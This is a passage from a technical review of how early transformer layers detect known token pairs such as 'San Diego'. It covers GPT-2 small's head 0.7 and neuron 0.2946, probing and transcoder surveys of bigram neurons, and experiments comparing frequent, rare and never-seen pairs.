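To check the account, Gibson used it to search the entire vocabulary for known bigrams without running the model on any collection of texts. The April version describes two filters:

1. For each current token, compute head 0.7's content score for every possible preceding token. Keep the pairs that score far above the average for that current token, by about 4.0. The preceding token must also score higher than the current token itself, since the head would otherwise stay on the current token.
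2. For each remaining pair, add the direct-path contribution to the contribution of head 0.7, assuming that the head gives all its attention to the preceding token. Keep the pairs for which this sum exceeds a threshold.

The first filter reduces 2.5 billion pairs to about one million, an average of about twenty first tokens for each second token. If the scores are the inputs to the softmax, a lead of 4.0 gives a token about 55 times the attention an average token would get at the same position. According to the April version, the million pairs still include a lot of nonsense, and the second filter makes the results much cleaner.

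The published April list has about 190 pairs, including "San Diego", "Hong Kong", "Harry Potter", "fossil fuels" and "Planned Parenthood". Both tokens in every pair have a space before them. Gibson chose the threshold so that the list would fit in the post, and judged from reading the pairs, without counting them in a corpus, that at least half were real.

Even so, the share is far above chance. If as many as one million of the 2.5 billion possible pairs were real names or phrases, a random selection would contain about one real pair in 2,500. Head 0.7 and neuron 0.2946 must carry a lot of information about which tokens go together. The method uses hardly any text, so this information must come from the model's weights.

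It's less clear how much of the result comes from the neuron. Head 0.7's content scores already rank real partners highly, as the comparison with OpenWebText showed, so the first filter alone should produce many more real pairs than chance. Gibson reports that the second filter helps but doesn't say by how much. Running the same procedure with other first-layer neurons would show whether the list is specific to 0.2946.

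The rewrite changes the first filter to place each pair in a fixed, generic text and require the preceding token to receive at least a certain share of head 0.7's attention. A single text is probably adequate because positions differ little after the start of a text. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the length of GPT-2's position vectors varies only moderately after the first 100 tokens. The same pair could behave differently near the start of a text.

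The list in the rewrite has 260 pairs, including "Tom Brady", "Industrial Revolution" and "stock market". It shares only a few pairs with the April list, so the output depends heavily on the details of the filter. The shared pairs include "Final Fantasy" and "Mountain Caller", which doesn't look like a real name.

The filtering takes less than a second on a T4, a modest graphics processor. Gibson doesn't claim a fundamental speed advantage, since the method still scores all 2.5 billion pairs. An alternative is to run every pair through the model and use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The extraction is mainly a test of the proposed circuit, because a badly wrong account of the head and the neuron would be unlikely to yield so many real names.

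However, the test measures only how many of the listed pairs are real, not how many real pairs are missing from the list. According to the April version, the neuron stays inactive on some known names, so it may respond to only a small fraction of the bigrams that GPT-2 small treats as familiar.

### Errors in the lists

The pairs that are not ordinary names or phrases fall into several groups:

| Kind of pair | April version | Rewrite |
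|---|---|---|
| Real name, cut off by the tokenizer | "Joe Rog", "Philadelphia Inqu" | "Zach Gal", "Robert Down" |
| False combination of plausible parts | "Marshall Kong", "Orange Guard" | "Pope Anna", "Orlando Lightning" |
| Real name with something missing in the middle | "Call Duty", "Madison Garden" | "Fall Boy", "Philip Dick" |

"Joe Rog" is presumably the start of "Joe Rogan", whose surname GPT-2 splits into more than one token, so the cut-off names are not really errors. The neuron can already respond at "Rog" because a first-layer head at that position can attend to "Joe", though not to the rest of the surname, which comes later.

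The theory of shared neurons predicts this kind of false combination. "Marshall Kong" appears next to "Hong Kong", and "Orange Guard" joins the beginning of "Orange County" to the end of "Coast Guard". The April version reports that for many famous surnames, about five first names pass both filters. It attributes this to first names generally making a large contribution through head 0.7, so the neuron cannot filter out a wrong one if the head already attends to it.

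Some first tokens seem to pass with almost any second token, probably because their value of $v$ is very high. "Serge", for example, occurs nine times in the April list, in pairs such as "Serge Johnson", "Serge sheet" and "Serge balls". The second filter only tests the sum of the contributions, so a very strong first token can compensate for a weak second one. This would be a failure of the prefix check, because "Serge" surely doesn't begin more known bigrams than most other first names.

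In the rewrite, Gibson predicts such false matches and suggests that training doesn't remove them because only a small fraction of all token pairs ever occurs in text. A wrong response to a pair like "Marshall Kong" therefore adds almost nothing to the model's loss.

The names with something missing in the middle need a different explanation. "Call Duty" leaves out the "of" in the video game title *Call of Duty*, "Major Baseball" leaves out "League", and "Madison Garden" leaves out the "Square" in the name of the New York arena. The April list also has "Salt City", "Major Soccer" and "Ghost Shell" (from *Ghost in the Shell*). The rewrite adds "Fall Boy" for the band Fall Out Boy, "Philip Dick" for the writer Philip K. Dick, and "Harper Row" for the publisher Harper & Row.

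These pairs suggest that head 0.7 matches tokens two or three positions apart as well as adjacent ones. This is an inference from the lists that Gibson did not test. It fits the head's weights, because the content scores don't depend on distance and the positional pattern covers about five tokens. Chance confusions between unrelated names could explain one or two such pairs, but are unlikely to explain nine that each match a well-known name or title.

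If this reading is right, the mistake is in the filter, which treats the two tokens as adjacent, and not in the model. In real text, the head would attend from "Garden" to "Madison", skipping "Square". One could check this by running the model on "Madison Square Garden", looking at head 0.7's attention from "Garden", and then replacing "Madison" to see whether neuron 0.2946 becomes less active.

It would also change the description of the neuron, which would respond to known partners within a short stretch of text, not only to known bigrams. This matters for any comparison with bigram counts, because "Fall" presumably almost never comes directly before "Boy" in GPT-2's training text, yet the pair passes as known. Gibson used no corpus counts in either version, so "known" and "unknown" depend on a person's judgement of what looks familiar.

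### Missing experiments and later work

Neither version reports an experiment in which Gibson removed head 0.7 or changed its attention. This gap in the evidence linking the head to the neuron is smaller than it may seem, because within the first layer the head's measured contribution to the neuron's pre-activation is nearly the same as the amount by which removing the head would change it.

The more useful experiment would force head 0.7 to attend fully to the first token of an unknown pair, such as "Shark" before "car". If neuron 0.2946 then became active at "car", the spread of attention would normally be keeping it inactive. If it stayed inactive, the contribution of "Shark" or "car" would be too low even with full attention, and the change in attention would not be needed to explain this example. Running this test on many pairs would show how often the match determines whether the neuron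 activates and how often the suffix and prefix checks are enough.

The neuron responds to more than familiarity. The April version mentions that, on Neuronpedia, the neuron seems to respond somewhat more to American topics, although a wide variety of known names appears further down. Gibson considers this irrelevant for the extraction, which uses only the contributions of head 0.7 and the direct path. However, later layers receive the neuron's total activation, which also includes the contributions of all the other heads. That activation alone could not distinguish a known bigram from text about the United States. The April version suggests that the MLP combines several neurons of this kind, which would make the signal more reliable.

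The study has not been peer reviewed, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the result for neuron 0.2946. The closest independent support comes from two weight analyses of head 0.7, one in *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* and one by Kamoda and colleagues, but neither examines the neurons. Gibson (2025) later studied the wide heads of the same layer in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*.

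### A possible purpose

One hypothesis is that a neuron that is active on known bigrams in general helps the model handle interference from superposition. If the MLP represents many bigrams on shared neurons, an unknown pair such as "San Kong" partly activates the codes of known ones. Later layers could ignore this interference whenever the neuron that signals a known bigram is inactive.

Gibson reports no test of this idea. One test would be to switch off neuron 0.2946 at "Diego" in "San Diego" and measure whether later layers make less use of the name. Another would be to activate it at an unknown pair and look for signs that the model treats the interference as real information. If neither change had more effect than altering a typical neuron, 0.2946 might just be one of many neurons that together represent particular bigrams.

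The false combinations in the lists also count somewhat against the hypothesis. Interference should be strongest when the two tokens come from different known bigrams, as in "Marshall Kong", and the signal sometimes fails for these pairs. Such pairs may be too rare to matter in training. But unfamiliar pairs as a whole are common, because new text constantly brings together words that have seldom or never been adjacent. A signal that is correct for most unfamiliar pairs could still be useful.

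## Surveys of neurons and learned features: how bigrams are represented once they arrive

Neuron 0.2946 is active on many known bigrams, so later layers can't use it to distinguish "San Diego" from "Hong Kong". To treat San Diego as a particular city, a model needs activity specific to that bigram, which could come from a single neuron reserved for it or from a group of neurons that each respond to many bigrams. Surveys of whole layers mostly suggest that models use shared neurons, at least in ordinary models with up to several billion parameters.

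### Early neurons for split words

The first clear examples of early neurons for multi-token words came in 2022, from models with an activation function called SoLU. SoLU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by a softmax over the whole layer, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others, and a feature spread over many neurons becomes faint. One early neuron in these models responds to "ing" when it completes "Trending", and many others respond to compound words. Three early neurons respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. The preceding token alone would often not be enough to identify the language, so these three presumably depend on attention heads that look further back.

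SoLU encourages dedicated neurons, so these examples are weak evidence about ordinary models. The same researchers had made almost no progress with early neurons in those models. In a blinded comparison of neurons from models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible interpretation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. But the raters spent only a minute or two on each neuron and looked only at texts that strongly activated it. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron's strongest examples may not represent its overall behaviour.

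### Probing for compound words

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for bigram neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe measures how well a single neuron separates texts with a feature from texts without it. They started the search in layer 1 because Pythia's first MLP, in layer 0, receives only the current token.

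They chose 21 compound terms, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The candidates were the thousand most frequent alphabetical bigrams in the test part of the Pile. They dropped any pair in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, and then selected by hand. ("San Diego" would probably fail the probability filter, since "Diego" so often follows "San".)

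For each term, they collected up to 2,000 short texts that end with it and two kinds of hard negatives. For "social security", up to 4,000 texts end with the first word followed by a different one, as in "social media", and up to 4,000 end with the second word preceded by a different one, as in "national security". A neuron that responds to "security" regardless of the preceding word would fail on the last group.

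Many single neurons passed the test almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on much more text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 1.111 in Pythia 70M, for example, responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", and anyone who looked only at those examples would have missed its response to "prime factors".

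A few such neurons together can still identify a pair. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. Each also responds to other phrases, some more strongly. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data, because the three neurons rarely respond to the same other phrases. Theory predicts this averaging for shared neurons, although the theoretical constructions use dozens of neurons rather than three.

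For most terms, between one and five neurons scored clearly higher than the rest, but all of the best 50 scored well, so the full group may be larger. Single neurons also predicted the terms better than single random mixtures of neurons did, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are meaningful units. An untrained MLP might give a similar result, though, since its nonlinearity also acts on one neuron at a time.

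Gurnee and colleagues' other evidence comes from the weights. Neurons in early layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, a pattern they derive from an idealised model of sharing. But a neuron dedicated to a single bigram also needs a negative bias, like the −2.0 in the "San Diego" example, so the pattern is better evidence of pair detection in general than of sharing.

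### Detectors in larger models

Larger models seem to have more dedicated neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran the OPT family of models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens and recorded which neurons were active at each position. OPT uses the ReLU, so an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero.

They define a token detector as a neuron with one to five trigger tokens. Each trigger must activate the neuron at least 95% of the time, and the triggers together must account for at least 95% of its activations. OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors, which is few for a model with more than 35,000 neurons in each layer. A detector's triggers are usually variants of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

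The distribution of detectors over layers also changes with model size. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the first few layers and then falls, whereas models with at least 13 billion parameters already have many in the first layer. In OPT-66B, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but the detectors in all layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer covers mostly new tokens.

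None of these token detectors needs a previous-token head, since the direct path is enough. There is less evidence for longer sequences. Voita and colleagues applied the same 95% rules to trigrams, allowing up to 50 triggers per neuron, and found that the number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. They don't count bigram detectors, and report only that fewer different bigrams account for a neuron's activations in larger models.

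The rules also can't distinguish a sequence detector from a rare-token detector. Suppose a neuron responds to "Diego" whatever comes before it. If "Diego" occurs in only 40 different trigrams in the sample, the neuron is active on all 40 and on nothing else, so it counts as a trigram detector. Hard negatives like those in the Pythia survey would exclude such cases.

Another complication is that many neurons were never active on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, and they make up more than 70% of some early layers of OPT-66B. Some of them might respond to sequences, possibly including bigrams, that are too rare to appear in the sample.

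The two surveys conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The largest Pythia model in the first survey has 6.9 billion parameters, well below the size at which trigram detectors become much more common in OPT. The first survey also probes for neurons that respond to a chosen bigram, while the OPT survey starts from the neurons and keeps the most specialised. A layer could contain a few thousand dedicated neurons and still represent most bigrams with shared ones.

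Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can have dedicated neurons because these layers represent simple patterns, which are limited in number. This is plausible for tokens but less so for bigrams. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count 30.9 million different phrase bigrams in a one-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

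### A larger test with transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that researchers train after the model itself is finished. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it, it approximates the layer with a wider one in which only a few units are active at a time. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

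$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $f$ is a feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what it adds to the output. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs its own input, so it doesn't model how the MLP turns its input into its output. The Gemma Scope transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 4B have about 262,000 features per layer, while each MLP has 10,240 neurons.

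On 113 general classification tasks, neurons did as well as transcoder features or better in every model that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. The transcoders consistently won only on the compound-word tasks from the Pythia survey, so the two researchers built a larger version with 1,500 bigrams:

1. They kept FineWeb bigrams with at least 3,000 occurrences in the billion-token sample and enough negative examples, which left 11,614.
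2. They ranked these by pointwise mutual information, $\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$, which compares a pair's frequency with what chance would give. The 1,500 highest range from 5.26 to 14.30. Even the lowest value means at least 38 times the chance frequency, assuming that the logarithm has base 2 or higher.
3. For each bigram they took 1,600 texts with the pair, 800 with the second word after a different first word, and 800 with the first word before a different second word.
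4. They trained probes on one or more neurons or features in each of the layers 0 to 5, and measured the AUC on separate texts. This is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half.
5. They also selected the best single neuron or feature from these six layers for each bigram, and checked whether the text that activates it most contains the bigram. The last column below gives the share of bigrams for which it does.

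| Neurons or features | AUC with one, range over layers | AUC with eight, range over layers | Top example contains the bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope features | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
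| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons outside the routed experts | 0.723–0.873 | 0.895–0.987 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons, which matches the results for eight-neuron probes much better than those for single-neuron probes. In Gemma 3 4B, going from one neuron to eight raises the AUC from below 0.9 to about 0.985, removing most of the remaining errors. The MLPs in these models are gated, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. Detection is still spread across several neurons, even though a single neuron could in theory use this multiplication to reject some false pairs.

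Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLPs contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that activates eight of them for each token. With 704 neurons per expert, a layer has about 90,000 routed neurons, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the 20.1% to this larger number of neurons, in line with the trend in OPT. The router could also contribute, since a neuron can be active only on tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the router tends to send "Diego" after "San" to one expert, that expert's neurons have fewer other phrases to respond to.

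### Why a neuron can score well without being dedicated

The probe and the top example measure different things. A neuron could output 3 for "social security", 1 when only one of the two words is present, and 5 for "prime factors". In the test for "social security", every positive example would score higher than every negative one, so the AUC would be 1. The test doesn't contain "prime factors", so the neuron's response to that bigram wouldn't lower the AUC. In a large corpus, however, its top examples would all be "prime factors".

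The mix of examples also matters, because half of the texts in the test contain the bigram, whereas a pair that occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens appears only three times per million. If a neuron exceeded some threshold on 95% of those occurrences and on 1% of all other tokens, it would do so about three times per million tokens on the bigram and about 10,000 times on other tokens.

A match rate of 0% therefore means that none of the 1,500 bigrams was the strongest trigger of its selected neuron. The neurons may still respond to these bigrams. A neuron could respond clearly to twenty of them and still count as a match for at most one.

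The AUC also contains some evidence about attention. If a neuron depended only on the current token, it would give the same value to "social security" and "national security". It could separate the positive examples from the half of the negatives that end in a different word, but would be tied on the other half:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75 .$$

In layer 0 of Gemma 3 4B, single neurons reach an average of 0.891, so attention in the first layer must already deliver useful information to the first MLP, as it does in GPT-2 small. A head that summarises the wider context would also help the probe, because "security" after "social" tends to appear in texts about pensions and benefits, so the information need not be the preceding token itself. Gurnee and colleagues mention this kind of confounding in their test.

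A neuron can also reach a perfect AUC without responding to the combination. If it adds one contribution from "social" and another from "security", its value is highest when both are present. It therefore separates the bigram from both kinds of negatives, even though the interaction contrast of its pre-activation is zero. Neither survey systematically used mixtures of two familiar bigrams, such as "San Kong", as negatives, although these are the hardest cases for shared neurons.

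### Whether the transcoder's bigrams are the model's

Shabalin and Piotrowski write that they are uncertain how far Gemma 3 4B itself represents separate features for these bigrams. The 75.6% is therefore not firm evidence that the transcoder uncovers features the model already has for most of them.

The share of bigrams that a transcoder matches depends heavily on how it is trained. A transcoder for Qwen 3 4B matched 21.7% of the bigrams when trained with a Matryoshka objective, which trains nested subsets of the features to work without the rest. A plain version had a similar AUC but matched only 2.6%. Both used the same Qwen model, so the difference comes from the transcoder.

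Sparse training could also create bigram features even if the MLP doesn't detect bigrams. If an MLP's output for "San Diego" were just the sum of a part for "San" and a part for "Diego", a transcoder could reproduce it with two features. But a single feature for the pair would use fewer active units, which the training objective rewards, and "San Diego" is frequent enough for that reduction to matter.

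Other results in the same study raise doubts about transcoder features in general. The study defines a "neuron feature" as one whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. Neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in the middle and late layers of Gemma 3 4B, but almost none in the early layers. The bigram features in layers 0 to 5 are therefore probably not neuron features.

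Features that don't match neurons are much less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. At a width of 256,000, about 20,400 features appeared in both transcoders, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. By these figures, only about 3% of the remaining features recurred. In the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer, the non-neuron features also explained little of how the MLP's output changes when its input changes slightly. Their alignment with the real MLP was about 0.05, compared with 0.3 for the whole transcoder.

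These doubts may apply less to bigram features, because layer 22 is far from the layers in the bigram test and frequent pairs could be among the few features that recur. Training several transcoders on layers 0 to 5 and comparing only their bigram features would show whether those features recur. Researchers could then run a causal test by switching off the group of neurons that contributes most to "San Diego" and checking whether later layers still treat it as a city.

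### From features back to heads

The surveys show that early layers contain information about word pairs, but do little to identify which heads supply it. Gurnee and colleagues assumed that a previous-token head supplies the first word, but did not trace any of their neurons to a particular head. Voita and colleagues recorded neuron activity without examining attention. The circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied in detail involve line breaks, arithmetic, distress and the word "red".

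Transcoder features could make the tracing easier because a single encoder vector replaces the many neurons that share the bigram. The pre-activation of a first-layer feature splits into the same direct-path and head terms as a neuron's. One could compute each head's contribution at "Diego", then replace "San" with "Juan" and see which contributions change. However, the result would describe how the transcoder detects the bigram, so one would have to check it against the neurons.

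Gibson has connected heads to neurons on a larger scale in GPT-2 small, though not for bigrams. Using the constant-denominator shortcut for wide heads, he found hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text, including some that were inactive on the text he used to set the constants. The shortcut fails for local heads, so a similar survey of bigram neurons would need another way to estimate those heads' attention.

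Both probing surveys also chose their targets from frequent pairs. The Pythia terms come from the thousand most common bigrams in their corpus, and every FineWeb pair occurs at least 3,000 times. The negatives come from natural text too, so each negative pair occurs at least once in its source corpus. "National security" may be as familiar to a model as "social security". The probes therefore measure how well neurons distinguish one familiar pair from other pairs that share a word with it, not whether they respond differently to a pair the model has never encountered.

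## Comparing frequent, rare and never-seen pairs

Two hypotheses could explain why an early neuron is active at "San Diego" and inactive at "San Thursday". The head might add the same information about "San" in both cases, so that only the MLP distinguishes the pairs (fixed delivery). Or the head might attend more to "San" at "Diego" than at "Thursday" (pair-dependent delivery).

GPT-2 small provides some evidence that how strongly a head delivers the previous token depends on the pair. Real predecessors rank high in head 0.7's affinities, and in Gibson's examples the head concentrated on the preceding token only when the pair was known. But the affinities come from the weights alone, and the examples are a handful of pairs that Gibson sorted by judgement. A general answer requires testing many pairs with known counts.

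### What a fair comparison needs

Counts of token pairs should come from the model's training text, split with the model's own tokenizer. This is possible for Pythia, whose training text, the Pile, is available. OpenAI never released WebText, GPT-2's training text, so researchers use OpenWebText as a stand-in.

OpenWebText is probably a good enough stand-in for GPT-2's training text for frequent pairs, but it is less reliable for never-seen ones. Suppose the two collections were independent samples of the same size from the same source. A pair that occurs three times per collection on average would have a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of being missing from a given one, and a pair that occurs once on average would have a probability of 37%. Some pairs with a zero count in OpenWebText will therefore have occurred in GPT-2's training text.

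The familiar and unfamiliar pairs should also contain the same tokens. Head 0.7 attends more to rare tokens, so a group of pairs with rarer first tokens would get more attention for that reason alone. Recombining familiar pairs avoids this problem. For example, "San Kong" and "Hong Diego" have the same first tokens and the same second tokens as "San Diego" and "Hong Kong".

Association strength is harder to match. With pointwise mutual information (PMI) in natural logarithms, the count of a pair is

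$$c(a,b) = N\,p(a)\,p(b)\,e^{\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjacent pairs in the corpus. Once the two token frequencies and the PMI are fixed, the count is fixed too. It is therefore impossible to match pairs on all three and still compare frequent pairs with rare ones.

Two comparisons can help distinguish the effect of a pair's count from the effect of the association between its tokens. The first keeps the tokens the same and lets count and association vary together, as recombination does. The second keeps the association the same and compares pairs of common tokens with pairs of rare tokens, after subtracting the effect each token has in other pairs. If a head's attention changes with the count only in the first comparison, the head is probably sensitive to association rather than frequency.

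For never-seen pairs the PMI is minus infinity, so the expected count $N\,p(a)\,p(b)$ is more useful. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 would be adjacent about once by chance, so the absence of the pair means little. Two tokens that each make up one in 10,000 would be adjacent about 100 times by chance, so if the pair never appears, something in the language keeps them apart.

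Never-seen pairs differ in plausibility, so the comparison needs to control for it. "San Thursday" is an odd combination, while an invented full name made from an ordinary first name and surname is plausible, though unfamiliar. A head could respond quite differently to the two.

The measuring tool can also work better for frequent pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined published sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They found that the autoencoders reconstruct the stream more accurately at tokens that are more frequent in OpenWebText. They found the same trend, though a weaker one, across the 92,000 most common bigrams.

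Their explanation is that short, frequent sequences dominate the autoencoder's training examples, so it uses many of its features for them. They estimate that almost 70% of the features reconstruct common bigrams. The trend is weaker for bigrams, they suggest, partly because fewer bigrams are very frequent and because the common ones consist of common tokens.

Reconstruction error does not measure a head's contribution in any of the three senses (attention weight, weighted amount or removal effect), and the 92,000 bigrams include no never-seen pairs. The result still matters for method, because a researcher who compared frequent and rare pairs through an autoencoder's features might find a difference that comes from the autoencoder and not from GPT-2. Transcoders could have the same problem, but attention weights and neuron pre-activations avoid it.

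### Never-seen pairs that a model can still handle

A pair may be absent from the training text and still fit a pattern that the model has learned. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, demonstrate this with an artificial language. It has 250 tokens in five categories of 50: M, N, P, Q and U, which is filler. Every M token can precede every N token, and every P token can precede every Q token, which gives 5,000 bigrams.

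Each bigram occurs in exactly one of 10,000 five-token sequences. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to the training set and 10% each to the validation and test sets. About 500 bigrams therefore occur only in the test set, although the training set contains their tokens in many other combinations.

The researchers trained three small transformers on this language. In the middle one, with four layers and 32-dimensional embeddings, the probability assigned to the correct category approached 1 after about 1,000 training steps, but fell again as training continued to 500,000 steps. It fell further in a model with 128-dimensional embeddings. They attribute the decline to memorisation, which gradually displaced what the models had learned about categories.

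A second experiment compared familiar with held-out sequences of six tokens. A model that guesses uniformly among the language's 60 tokens needs $6 \log_2 60 = 35.44$ bits per sequence, while a model that knows the grammar perfectly but remembers no particular sequence needs 20.93. Early in training, the number of bits approached 20.93 for both kinds of sequence together. In the two larger models, it later fell below 20.93 for familiar sequences, which requires some memory of the sequences themselves, and rose above 20.93 for held-out sequences.

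Neither experiment measures a head's contribution. In the first, the current token alone is enough to predict the category of the next one, so no head needs to attend to earlier tokens. In the second, the held-out sequences are new, but nearly all of their adjacent pairs must have occurred in training. The experiments are more useful as a warning about the choice of pairs, because a model may treat a never-seen pair almost like a seen one if it fits a learned category. How similarly the model treats them can depend on its size and how long it was trained.

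Something similar happens in full-sized language models when researchers split words by hand. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B reads as single tokens and split each into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Because the tokenizer has a token for "cats", this pair should rarely if ever appear in the tokenized training text.

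Kaplan and colleagues then compared the residual stream at the word's last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words were correctly identified in at least one layer. For words split by a typing error, about 40% were correctly identified at the best layer. The input also included the preceding 100 tokens of text, which may have helped the model predict the word, but the researchers report only slightly lower rates without them.

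Many of these sequences consist of rare or never-seen bigrams that the model treats as known. The reverse also occurs. When the same researchers trained a classifier to separate real words from invented ones, the real words it mistook for nonsense were often rare, such as "Unitarianism". Counts and familiarity are clearly related but not interchangeable.

### Evidence that the MLP tells the pairs apart

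Some of the best evidence for fixed delivery comes from pairs that share their first token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* also uses hand-split words in Llama 2 7B, and scores each split by the cosine similarity between the layer-30 vectors for the last piece and the intact word. "Fo" followed by "lder" scores 0.94, so the model has largely rebuilt "folder", while "fo" followed by "od" scores only 0.51. Both pairs should be very rare in the training text, so frequency is unlikely to explain the difference.

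If attention depended strongly on the pair, its output should differ between "lder" and "od". Across 6,254 comparisons of this kind, layer 1's attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for splits with different first tokens. For head 27, the most important head, the figures were 0.998 and 0.144.

Cosine similarity ignores length, however. A head that gave "fo" three times as much attention before "lder" as before "od" could still write in nearly the same direction both times. To account for length, the researchers replaced the attention output in a successful split with the output from a failed one, including its length. The score fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, so the attention output from a failed split is nearly sufficient for success when the second piece is right.

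They also did the opposite replacement, inserting outputs from the successful split into the failed one. Inserting the attention output closed 1% of the gap to the successful word, and inserting the MLP output closed 53%. These figures are less informative than they look because the two splits differ only in their second token, which the MLP receives directly, so the MLP's output was bound to carry most of the difference.

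Splits that share their second token can differ in how well they rebuild a word. For example, "po" followed by "or" rebuilds "poor" well, while "err" followed by "or" rebuilds "error" badly. For such splits, inserting the attention output closed 53% of the gap. Almost all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, and replacing the attention pattern changed very little. In this model, layer 1's attention mainly passes on which token came first, as fixed delivery requires.

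Each input contains only a start-of-text marker and the two pieces, so a head at the second piece can attend to just three positions. In GPT-2 small, head 0.7 spread its attention over about five tokens on unknown pairs, which is impossible in inputs this short. Pair-dependent attention could therefore be much weaker in this experiment than in ordinary text.

Llama 2 also combines the pieces of a word in earlier layers than GPT-2 does. Across twelve models, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that those with rotary position embeddings mostly combine two-piece words within one to three layers, while those with learned position vectors take five to ten. Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 1 closed 60.5% of the gap in Llama 2 7B but only 2.3% in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 small was not among the twelve. The detailed comparison of attention outputs covers only Llama 2 7B, so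 it doesn't rule out pair-dependent attention in GPT-2's first layer.

An earlier study of names also favours fixed delivery. In a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind investigated how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They simplified the circuit for two-token names to one that adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname and passes the sum through the MLPs of layers 2 to 6. The first-name vector replaces what heads in layers 0 and 1 bring from the preceding token.

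This version of the model uses the same vector for "Michael" whether the surname is "Jordan" or "Duncan". It still identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Recalling these facts therefore doesn't usually require attention that depends on the pair, although the full model might use it too.

The team then checked where the model starts to do more than add together information about the two names. If an MLP treated the names separately, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would add up to the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". On a scale from 0% (the totals are equal) to 100% (the equality breaks completely), most of the MLPs scored 60% to 70%. The input to layer 2 satisfies the equality by construction, so the MLPs must be what breaks it.

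They also applied the interaction contrast, which they call "non-linear excess", to neurons that directly influence the later head that reads off the sport. Each neuron's own nonlinearity accounted for a median of about 23% of its contrast, so they concluded that earlier MLPs had already detected part of the combination. Pair detection in this model appears to be spread over several layers, which is consistent with the drop in performance when they cut the connections between MLPs.

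In one experiment, they combined every single-token first name in their data with every single-token surname and sorted the results into known and unknown names. The MLP output vectors were longer for known names, even in layer 1. This counted against a hypothesis they had been testing, that the early MLPs scramble all names alike and only later MLPs distinguish known names from unknown ones.

The recombination controls for many differences between tokens but doesn't fully balance them. A first name shared by many athletes appears in more of the known names, so some of the difference in length could come from the individual tokens. Longer outputs also don't show whether the MLP's input already differed. For layers 2 to 6, a similar result in the simplified version suggests that the MLPs are enough to produce the difference. That version leaves out the MLP of layer 1, so we don't know whether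 the same is true of the earliest MLP in Pythia that can detect pairs.

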